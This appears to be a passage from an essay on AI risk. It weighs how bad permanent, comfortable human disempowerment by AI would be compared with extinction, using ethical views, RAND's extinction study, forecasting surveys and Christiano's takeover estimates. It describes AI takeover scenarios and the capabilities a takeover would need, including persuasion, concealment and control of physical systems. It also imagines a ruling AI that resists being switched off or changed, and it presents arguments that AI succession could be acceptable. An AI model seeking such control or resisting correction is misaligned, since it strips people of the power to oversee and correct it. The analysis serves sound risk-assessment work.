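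All this assumes that twice the resources can produce twice the value. The essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *Convergence and Compromise*, also considers "bounded" views, on which the value of the future can't exceed some limit. Eight billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10¹⁷ lives of 80 years. If value rises towards a limit and 10¹⁵ good lives are enough to reach half of it, the people on Earth would achieve 99% of the possible value, and losing the galaxy would hardly matter. If it took 10²⁰ lives to get halfway, they would achieve only 0.1%. Someone with a bounded view therefore has to estimate how many lives it takes to get near the limit before deciding whether comfortable disempowerment is a catastrophe, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

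### People alive today

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Failing to create a happy person is bad for nobody, because that person never exists. A narrow version would count the deaths of people alive at the time, but not the absence of people who could have lived in other galaxies.

Suppose eight billion people each have 40 years left to live. Extinction would take 320 billion years of life from them. Under comfortable AI rule they would live those years, and perhaps more if medicine improved. If losing political influence made each year 5% worse, the loss would be equivalent to 16 billion years of life, one-twentieth of the loss from extinction. On this view s is about 5%, so even a probable and permanent loss of control would add little to the risk budget.

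A supporter of the premise could answer that people want not only comfort for themselves but also for their languages, religions and families to shape what comes later, and that AI rule might frustrate those wishes on a huge scale. This raises the figure, but probably not by much. If everyone alive had to choose between dying tomorrow and living comfortably without any say in government, very few would choose death.

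The person-affecting reply also makes extinction much less bad, because it disregards the loss of the unborn generations that make extinction seem so much worse than a disaster that kills, say, 90% of people. A critic can't consistently cite that loss to argue for spending more on pandemics and then ignore it when discussing AI. People who hold person-affecting views can also still object to AI rule. Most of them think it wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, so they would have a strong objection to a regime that made people miserable for many generations.

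### AI systems as successors

The formula treats AI systems as users of resources, but they might also have lives that matter. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if humans evolve into another intelligent and sentient species, or if artificial intelligence replaces them. She adds in a footnote that even the replacement of an extinct humanity by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

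Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, welcomes the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends embracing it with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

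In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that people could see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified, and that this felt to him like a choice. He is open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that kinship is a weak reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. He added that people should find out what kind of change they are being asked to support, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. He suggested treating AI as parents treat children, trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on which values to teach.

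Patel's argument is stronger here. If AI systems can have lives that matter, they can also have terrible lives or treat others terribly, and we can't rule that out by calling them successors. Some defenders of succession seem to accept that successors should be judged by how they live and treat others. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviewed Sutton for a podcast series about the "worthy successor", a phrase that implies some successors would be unworthy.

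Invented figures show how far the possibility of good successors might reduce s. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI systems in charge are sentient. If they are, there is a 75% chance that their lives are as valuable as those human rule would have produced, and a 25% chance that they are equally bad. Unfeeling systems achieve nothing. The expected value of a/u is

0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2,

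and s is 80%. Someone who was certain of sentience would get 50%, and someone who also thought good lives certain would get zero. If bad lives were likelier than good ones, s would exceed 100%, and AI rule would be worse than extinction with nothing afterwards. Researchers currently have little idea how to tell which AI systems deserve moral concern, as Carlsmith stresses, so a confident figure at either end would be hard to defend.

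The second reviewer suggested that people who kept control might enslave AI systems, hold their numbers far below the moral ideal, or create ones that suffered. Since people would probably never give up power on purpose, an accidental loss of control might be the only way to end a great wrong, and might be morally desirable. Carlsmith agrees that AI systems may have just claims to political rights, and says that humans have no deep right to power over them. He worries that people will lose control before they understand what is at stake. This answers the reviewer if human understanding improves with time, but not if people go on mistreating AI systems for centuries, because the delay itself would then be the disaster.

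### Would people have used the future well?

Another reply to the premise accepts that AI systems might waste the future but points out that humans might too. Aschenbrenner suspects that human society already does something close to maximising output, and he worries that people will become decadent and never leave the planet. An AI that pursued growth might settle space even if humans would not.

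*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) develops a much more general worry about human rule. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), part of that series, splits the value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates this with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the best feasible future, which multiply to 8%. Making survival certain would raise the total to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Keeping survival at 80% but making every surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

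One of the series' reasons for a low figure is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a serious failure in any one of them would make the total low. If a civilisation scored 60% on each of five factors, such as how it treats animals, how it treats digital minds and how it shares out resources, the product would be about 8%. People who are rich, free and peaceful could therefore still lose most of the value their future could have had.

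These arguments reduce the absolute stakes. If human rule would achieve 10% of what is possible, losing control would forfeit at most that 10%. But extinction would forfeit the same 10%, and the premise compares the two losses, so the ratio a/u changes only if AI systems would achieve something themselves.

| Value of the future under human control (u) | Value under AI control (a) | Badness of disempowerment relative to extinction (s) |
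|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | −50%, a gain |

Pessimism about humanity therefore weakens the premise only if it comes with some optimism about AI. Carlsmith makes nearly this point to Aschenbrenner. He grants that enough pessimism about human civilisation changes the stakes, but says he is more hopeful about people, especially compared with AI systems that pursue arbitrary goals.

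*Better Futures* causes a problem for the usual classification. Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve "existential catastrophe" for futures of near-zero value, so a world under AI control that achieved 5% of the value of the best feasible future might count as having survived but failed to flourish. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value need not be barren. Today's world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low. Many people would regard such a world as a triumph and would struggle to see it as nearly as bad as extinction merely because distant galaxies went unused.

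### Self-government as a good in itself

Perhaps losing control is bad even if everyone lives well and the rest of the universe is used well. Adults generally object when somebody else runs their lives, even if that person does it well. On this view, a humanity that can't decide its own course has lost something that no amount of welfare can replace.

How bad the loss is depends on how self-government combines with other goods. If the value of the future is a weighted sum, and self-government has a weight of 20%, a comfortable and well-run future without it keeps 80% of its value. Greaves considers two thresholds for an existential catastrophe, and even at the lower one, a loss of 50% of the future's value, self-government would need to outweigh all other goods combined. If self-government works as a multiplier instead, so that welfare counts for little among people who don't direct their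 own lives, then losing four-fifths of self-government destroys four-fifths of the value, however high welfare is. The premise therefore depends on self-government working roughly as a multiplier.

People's behaviour doesn't clearly support either version. Millions of migrants have moved to the Gulf monarchies, where they have no vote, because they can earn more there. But they can usually go home, whereas subjects of a worldwide AI regime would have nowhere else to go. British suffragettes, many of them well off, went to prison for the vote. They also wanted other things, including better laws for women, so their sacrifice is only partial evidence that they valued the vote for itself.

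Sutton answers that most people never had control to lose. He told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over nuclear weapons or over who runs the nation states, and that even citizens of democracies often feel they don't control their governments. He recommends that people concentrate on their families and their own goals, which they can affect. His description of one person's situation is hard to dispute, since a single voter among 50 million almost never changes a result. But if 30 million of those voters change their minds, the government falls, whereas under permanent AI rule nothing would happen even if all 50 million agreed. Because the loss is collective, it could be grave for humanity even if each person hardly noticed it in daily life.

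The second reviewer also imagined a benign dictator, an AI system that cares about welfare and inequality and resists only attempts to switch it off or change it. If people's values are likely to get worse over time, it might be better for the present generation to create such a ruler by accident than to leave the future to its descendants. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if people can still direct large amounts of resources as they wish. That seems right about how the ruler would ordinarily behave, but he doesn't address the fact that its rule would be permanent. As with Bostrom's genie, people would be unable to correct a mistake.

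Defenders and opponents of succession agree that it should not be forced on people. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and Carlsmith wants any transfer of power to be one that humanity chose. These conditions rule out a takeover, but it is unclear whether they rule out gradual displacement, in which people might agree to every step. Carlsmith considers a world in which "ems", or software copies of human minds, gain all the power through mutually beneficial trades, although most humans would have rejected the result if they had thought about it. He calls this an edge case for his definition.

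The lack of consent also doesn't show that losing control is as bad as extinction. Taking power without consent is wrong, and may be very seriously wrong, but it doesn't by itself make the next billion years worthless. If the resulting future were excellent, people could condemn the takeover and still deny that it was as bad as extinction. Comfortable disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction only if AI systems waste what they control, or if self-government is worth more than nearly everything else that people care about.

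### Three outcomes, view by view

The table compares three permanent outcomes. In the first, everyone dies soon and painlessly. In the second, people live comfortably under AI rule on Earth. In the third, they live there in such misery that it would have been better for them not to exist. In every row except the one on succession, what the AI systems do elsewhere has no value and does no harm.

| Ethical view | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment | Miserable disempowerment |
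|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism: add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives | Enormously bad | Almost as bad, because people never settle other worlds | Slightly worse than extinction |
| Bounded total view: the same, up to a limit | Enormously bad | From trivial to almost as bad, depending on the limit | Worse than extinction |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Very bad for people alive at the time | Much less bad than extinction | Worse than extinction |
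| Strong priority for reducing suffering | Perhaps not bad at all | Perhaps worse than extinction, since comfortable people still suffer sometimes | Far worse than extinction |
| Priority for animals that humans harm | Perhaps an improvement | Depends on whether the harm continues | Depends on the same thing, but worse for people |
| Succession: AI systems have good lives of their own | A small part of the total value lost | A smaller part lost | Slightly worse than extinction |
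| Self-government outweighs all other goods | Enormously bad | Almost as bad | At least as bad |

Comfortable disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction according to totalism, some bounded views, and the view that self-government matters more than anything else. People who hold other views can accept every forecast about AI and still deny that losing control is nearly as bad as extinction, or agree only because they don't think extinction is a great loss.

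Moral views agree much more about a future in which people are miserable. Totalism, bounded views, person-affecting views that count miserable lives, and views that focus on suffering all rank it below extinction. The exceptions are views on which human life, or the continued existence of humanity, has great value however badly people fare. If a regime kept people poor and frightened but their lives were still worth living, totalism would rank that outcome slightly above extinction.

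The agreement on misery ends if there is any hope of escape. By Bostrom's figures, a civilisation that settled the accessible universe would contain at least a quadrillion times as many years of human life as eight billion people confined to the Earth. If a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, a totalist would prefer the miserable regime to extinction as long as the chance of eventually regaining that future was better than about one in a quadrillion. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering would prefer extinction even at far better odds, because the people who suffered under the regime would gain nothing from the later lives.

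## Risk estimates that count by weapon, by deaths or by outcome

An estimate of AI risk includes permanent loss of control only if the estimator chose to count it. Weapon-based estimates add up the ways a weapon or other lethal technology could kill people. Death-based estimates give the chance that deaths pass some threshold, whatever the cause. Outcome-based estimates give the chance that humanity's future is lost, with or without deaths. The first two leave out disempowerment without mass killing almost by definition. It is less clear how much risk they leave out, and whether outcome-based estimates measure it any better.

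### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explained it in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining three commonly cited existential risks: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to.

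Nuclear weapons ranked as the least likely means. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pathogens came closer, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't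 rule it out.

Deliberate heating of the planet was the strongest case against the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

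This finding is a problem for the narrowest form of the weapons objection, because heat-trapping gases are neither pathogens nor warheads. A critic can add deliberate heating to the risk budget, but the list of known means must then grow whenever somebody thinks of another.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would need four capabilities. It would have to make extinction its objective, control the relevant physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

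Vermeer writes that the team was interested only in "a complete wipeout of our species". The RAND extinction study therefore doesn't cover an AI that kills seven billion people and rules the rest forever, or one that takes control without killing anybody. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by other RAND researchers (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), advises governments and developers on how to prepare for loss of control.

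### Would two of the four capabilities be enough?

An AI that could control physical systems and persuade people would seem to have most of what it needs to disempower humanity. The table compares what each of the four capabilities would contribute to each outcome.

| Capability | To cause extinction | To take lasting control without mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction as an objective | Needed | Not needed. A takeover requires only some aim that control would serve, and gradual displacement requires no such aim. |
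| Control of physical systems | Needed, such as laboratories or chemical plants | Needed, but more of them, such as police forces, payments and electricity |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed | Needed, at least until the AI systems are secure |
| Running without human maintainers | Needed | Not needed to take control, but probably needed to keep it |

Two capabilities might therefore be enough to take control but not to keep it permanently, because AI systems that relied on human maintainers would have the same weakness as the East India Company.

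Disempowering humanity is harder than causing its extinction in some respects. A plot to release a pathogen might require only a few laboratories and a few deceived technicians, while governing a country means controlling many systems at once and getting millions of people to go along. Governments also guard the most important of those systems closely. Disempowerment seems to require fewer kinds of capability than extinction, but a higher level of some of them.

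Requiring the AI to aim at extinction also excludes deaths that nobody intends, such as those from the waste heat of industrial growth that Christiano described. Vermeer's team found that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which may be true of secretly manufactured gases but isn't true of waste heat.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three technologies. It also argues that the team measured the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory to control it. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

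The ratio understates the force involved. German troops had already invaded, thousands of people had died in the fighting, and the Dutch had reason to fear that other cities would be next. Allied armies freed the country five years later. The example supports the claim that gaining control takes far fewer deaths than extinction, but not the idea that control gained this way lasts.

One reader accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction, and another wanted a concrete example. The complaint about scope is reasonable. The Observatory answered that an AI already in control could kill everyone later, by any means and at any pace. That makes loss of control important as a step towards extinction, but anyone who accepts that permanent disempowerment is itself an existential catastrophe would think it important even if extinction never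 followed.

RAND's narrow scope is a bigger problem when Vermeer turns to policy. He opposes shutting down AI development over a highly uncertain risk of extinction. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, limiting heat-trapping chemicals, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety. Of these measures, only the safety research would do much about AI systems that gained control through property, official posts and persuasion.

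### Counting deaths

Forecasters can estimate deaths without guessing which weapon would cause them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast the chances of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The EA Forum summary gives these medians for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

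| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). If they had forecast permanent loss of control to AI, the gap between AI and nuclear weapons would presumably have been even wider, because a nuclear war on its own doesn't put AI systems in charge.

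Some of the forecasters' reasons for low figures apply only to killing. They argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but an AI that governed the cities could ignore remote villages. Other reasons, such as the expectation that people won't let AI run critical systems, count against disempowerment too.

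*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, gives the newest figures and uses the same 10% threshold. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters disagreed partly because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before deaths reached 10%. Forecasters who expect this might give a low figure for deaths but either a low or a much higher figure for loss of control, and an estimate that counts only deaths doesn't show which.

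A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Most forecasters had faulty infrastructure and cyberattacks in mind. A gradual transfer of control to AI might kill nobody and make the economy grow, so it would meet neither condition.

### Deaths that come after the loss

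Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort cases by who intends to kill, which may be nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes under the earliest in that order. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates and include other harms only where a story needs them.

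In two of the five stories, people lose control before the final deaths. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights, take over most work from 2030 and leave human voters in a minority. Solar panels then replace farms because they are more profitable. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most of those who remain starve. In the story about an AI's own intent, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Human allies help them win a war, and the survivors live pleasantly under their rule. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AI systems use them as fuel and building material.

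If the farms had stayed open, people would still have lost their influence over society, but Critch and Tsimerman would have had no omnicide to classify, and a count based on deaths would have recorded nothing. In the story with the war, the count would include the large portion of humanity killed in the war but would miss the AI rule that followed. If the two AI systems had won without a war, it would record nothing until the end.

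An estimate with a deadline can also leave out deaths that come later. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their median chance of extinction from AI was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. On those figures, most of the risk falls after 2100, the date forecasters usually use.

### Extinction "or" disempowerment

Some surveys combine loss of control and extinction in one question. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

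In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. Attendees are much more likely than other experts to be worried about AI. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers include extinction from any other cause.

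Let E be the chance of extinction and D the chance that people survive but are permanently disempowered. The answer to a question that merges the two outcomes is E + D. Someone who answers 25% might think that E is 24% and D is 1%, or the reverse, and the answer alone doesn't show which. If disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, the expected loss equals that of a 24.5% chance of extinction in the first case and a 13% chance in the second.

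Comments from the summit's respondents suggest that they weren't all forecasting the same thing. One put the chance of extinction below 10%, thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third asked how much control most people have even today over what they spend their time on.

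People who estimate the chances of both doom and extinction can differ widely in how much of their doom figure is extinction. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly put his chance of doom at about 12% and his chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. Extinction by 2050 would then be at least three-quarters of his total. A commenter who disagreed with him put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, or one-sixth of the total.

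We can't work out what share of AI takeovers would spare most people by subtracting one published estimate from another. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader compared two forecasts for 2100. Samotsvety gave misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over, barring an earlier catastrophe, while the XPT, a forecasting tournament, gave a 2.13% chance of mass deaths from AI. Different people made the two forecasts, so much of the 23-point gap may just mean that Samotsvety's 13 forecasters expected more trouble from AI in general.

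Statements by public figures are hard to compare for the same reason. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it may cover a much broader range of outcomes.

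### Christiano's separate figures

Christiano gave separate probabilities for deaths, takeover and other failures in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, where "powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%. A death-based count would therefore miss

46 − 20 = 26 percentage points.

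He defines takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. He says this need not kill anyone and may not even be an objectively terrible future, though he thinks it would be pretty bad on average.

| What happens | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Most humans die within ten years | Missed by a count of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
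| AI takeover | 22% | 11% | 11 points |
| Mass deaths without takeover, for example from war or terrorism | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Other failures | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Total | 46% | 20% | 26 points |

Christiano's examples of other failures are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Human dictators could be responsible for some of these, so the 15 points can't all count as loss of control to AI. Only the 11 points for takeover bear on the reply to the weapons objection.

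On Christiano's figures, takeover without mass killing accounts for at most those 11 points, and perhaps fewer. The 22% for takeover has no stated deadline, and 7 points of it are for cases in which the AI that people build doesn't take over but later builds smarter AI that does. The 11% for deaths covers only ten years. Christiano thinks almost all the takeover risk falls within ten years too, but the deaths could come later. If another 3 points of takeovers killed most people after the ten years, only 8 points would be left. He also defines "most humans" as more than half, so the 11 points would include a takeover that killed a third of humanity, even though that is a mass killing.

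Christiano says his numbers change from day to day and are good to about half a significant figure. Another AI researcher replied with rough estimates of his own. He put the chance of takeover at 24% and thought many people would go on to live fairly reasonable lives in about half of those cases, or 12 percentage points. He suspected that his numbers resembled Christiano's mostly because explicit probabilities on this subject carry little information. The agreement is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but both researchers estimated survival separately from takeover and thought it about as likely as not if a takeover happened. Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with that view but don't imply it.

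### Combining the headings

Adding up the risks under overlapping headings counts some catastrophes twice, as with AI and pathogens in the weapons objection, and the overlap may be large. In the 2026 survey, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every pathway that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The simplest way to find the chance of at least one of the catastrophes is to divide the possible futures into cases that can't overlap, give each a probability and add up the probabilities of the cases that include a catastrophe.

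The figures in this table are invented. Each row is the chance that humanity permanently loses its future in that particular way.

| How the future is lost | Chance | Weapon-based count | Death-based count | Outcome-based count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plague in which AI plays no part | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A plague that AI helps to make or release | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
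| A nuclear war that AI brings about | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI-run industry starves most people | 2% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| AI takes lasting control and most people live | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Total | 15% | 8% | 10% | 15% |

If the same analyst uses the usual headings, biological risk comes to 6%, nuclear risk to 2% and AI risk to 12%. These add up to 20%, although the chance of losing the future is only 15%, because AI-made plagues and AI-triggered wars appear under two headings. Someone persuaded by the weapons objection would delete the AI heading, which removes the 5 points of double counting but also 7 points that no other heading contains. The total would then be 8% instead of the correct 15%.

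Analysts can also double count when one harm follows another. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about the farms, people lose their influence and later starve, so an analyst with separate entries for gradual disempowerment and famine would count one catastrophe twice. It seems best to record the catastrophe when the loss becomes permanent, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did with their surveillance state, and to treat the later famine as part of it.

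Published forecasts are often hard to combine this way. The tournament's superforecasters gave median probabilities by 2100 of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, 4% for a nuclear one, 1.8% for a biological one and 0.05% for disasters that people don't cause, such as asteroid strikes. These add up to about 8%, and the total should be lower because the risks overlap. But when the organisers asked for the total directly, the median was 9%. Forecasters may have had other causes in mind, and medians from separate questions don't have to add up even if every forecaster is consistent.

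The 2026 survey can be misread in a similar way. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The 10% may include plagues and wars in which AI was the main cause, so the 5-point difference isn't the risk from plagues and nuclear war.

### Are outcomes too vague to forecast?

Statistical offices can establish by census whether a tenth of humanity has died, but they cannot certify that humanity has permanently lost control of its future. Vermeer's team doubted that probability estimates for such catastrophes were very useful to policymakers. Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity, and the odds of losing control are even harder to determine.

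AI Impacts' survey provides some evidence for the critics' view. It asked one group of respondents for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this happens specifically because humans can't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the small change in wording apparently affected the answers more than the logic of the question did.

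When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were concerned, its researchers wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. They settled on extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Greenblatt objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because he expected the economy to boom under AI rule and some people to survive.

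The researchers also asked a broader question, which according to the EA Forum account covered the chance that within a thousand years AI causes major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. This question would include AI rule that left people miserable, but still not AI rule that left them contented.

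The charge of vagueness therefore has some force. Forecasts of deaths define catastrophe clearly, but nobody can yet check their long-range probabilities. For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, because the outcomes would not be known for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared forecasts with events on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. This result gives little guidance on which group to believe about 2100.

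Much of the vagueness in outcome-based questions comes from combining three separate judgements, the c, p and s of the original argument. Forecasters have to decide whether AI systems will gain control (c), whether people could regain it (p), and how bad the loss would be (s). Observers could confirm only c within a few years of its happening, so a forecasting question should be about c alone.

Some existing forecasting questions and criteria partly measure disempowerment. The forecasting site Mantic lists a question from another of the institute's studies, on whether there will be an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's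 eight largest democracies will join China and Russia in that class. A published index can settle that question, but it measures how people govern other people. Greenblatt suggested counting AI systems as in control if they could easily kill or torture people whenever they wanted to. This captures the idea well, but it is hard to observe and also applies to some human governments.

Forecasters could be asked a resolvable question such as "By the end of 2100, will there have been ten consecutive years in which AI systems made the final decisions on policing, public spending and electricity supply in countries with more than half of the world's people, and in which people made at least one formal attempt to take back these powers but every such attempt failed?" A decision would be final if no living human could overrule it within 30 days, so rule by a dictator through obedient AI would not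 count. A formal attempt would be a law, a court order or a referendum, and it would fail if the AI systems were still making the decisions a year later. Forecasters could then estimate the probability that, if the answer was yes, more than 10% of people died in any five years of the period.

The weakest part is the requirement that somebody try. A contented population might never make an attempt, and the question would then resolve as "no" however helpless people had become. Regular drills could fill this gap. If a country had people run its electricity grid or its payments without AI for a week each year and published the results, a failed drill could count as a failed attempt. Ending the drills would also be a warning sign, though an ambiguous one, because governments also cancel exercises for reasons such as cost.

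Ten years of AI control would not prove that the control was permanent, because it would last that long about 35% of the time even if people had a 10% chance of recovery each year. The ten-year condition excludes brief accidents and leaves permanence to a separate estimate. AI systems in control might also control the statistics. Panels in several countries would make the answer harder to fake, but they couldn't guarantee its accuracy.

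Forecasters could test their skill on a smaller version of the question, such as whether the same conditions will hold for one year in any country of at least ten million people by 2035. A "no" would be weak evidence about 2100, but it would show which forecasters had been too alarmed about the early stages, and a "yes" would be hard to dismiss.

Separate questions would also let people with different values use the same forecast. Suppose forecasters give a 6% chance of disempowerment by 2100 without mass killing, and the chance that it would then be permanent is 50%. Someone who thinks this loss would be 80% as bad as extinction would enter 2.4 percentage points in the risk budget. Someone with a narrow person-affecting view who thinks it would be 5% as bad would enter 0.15 points.
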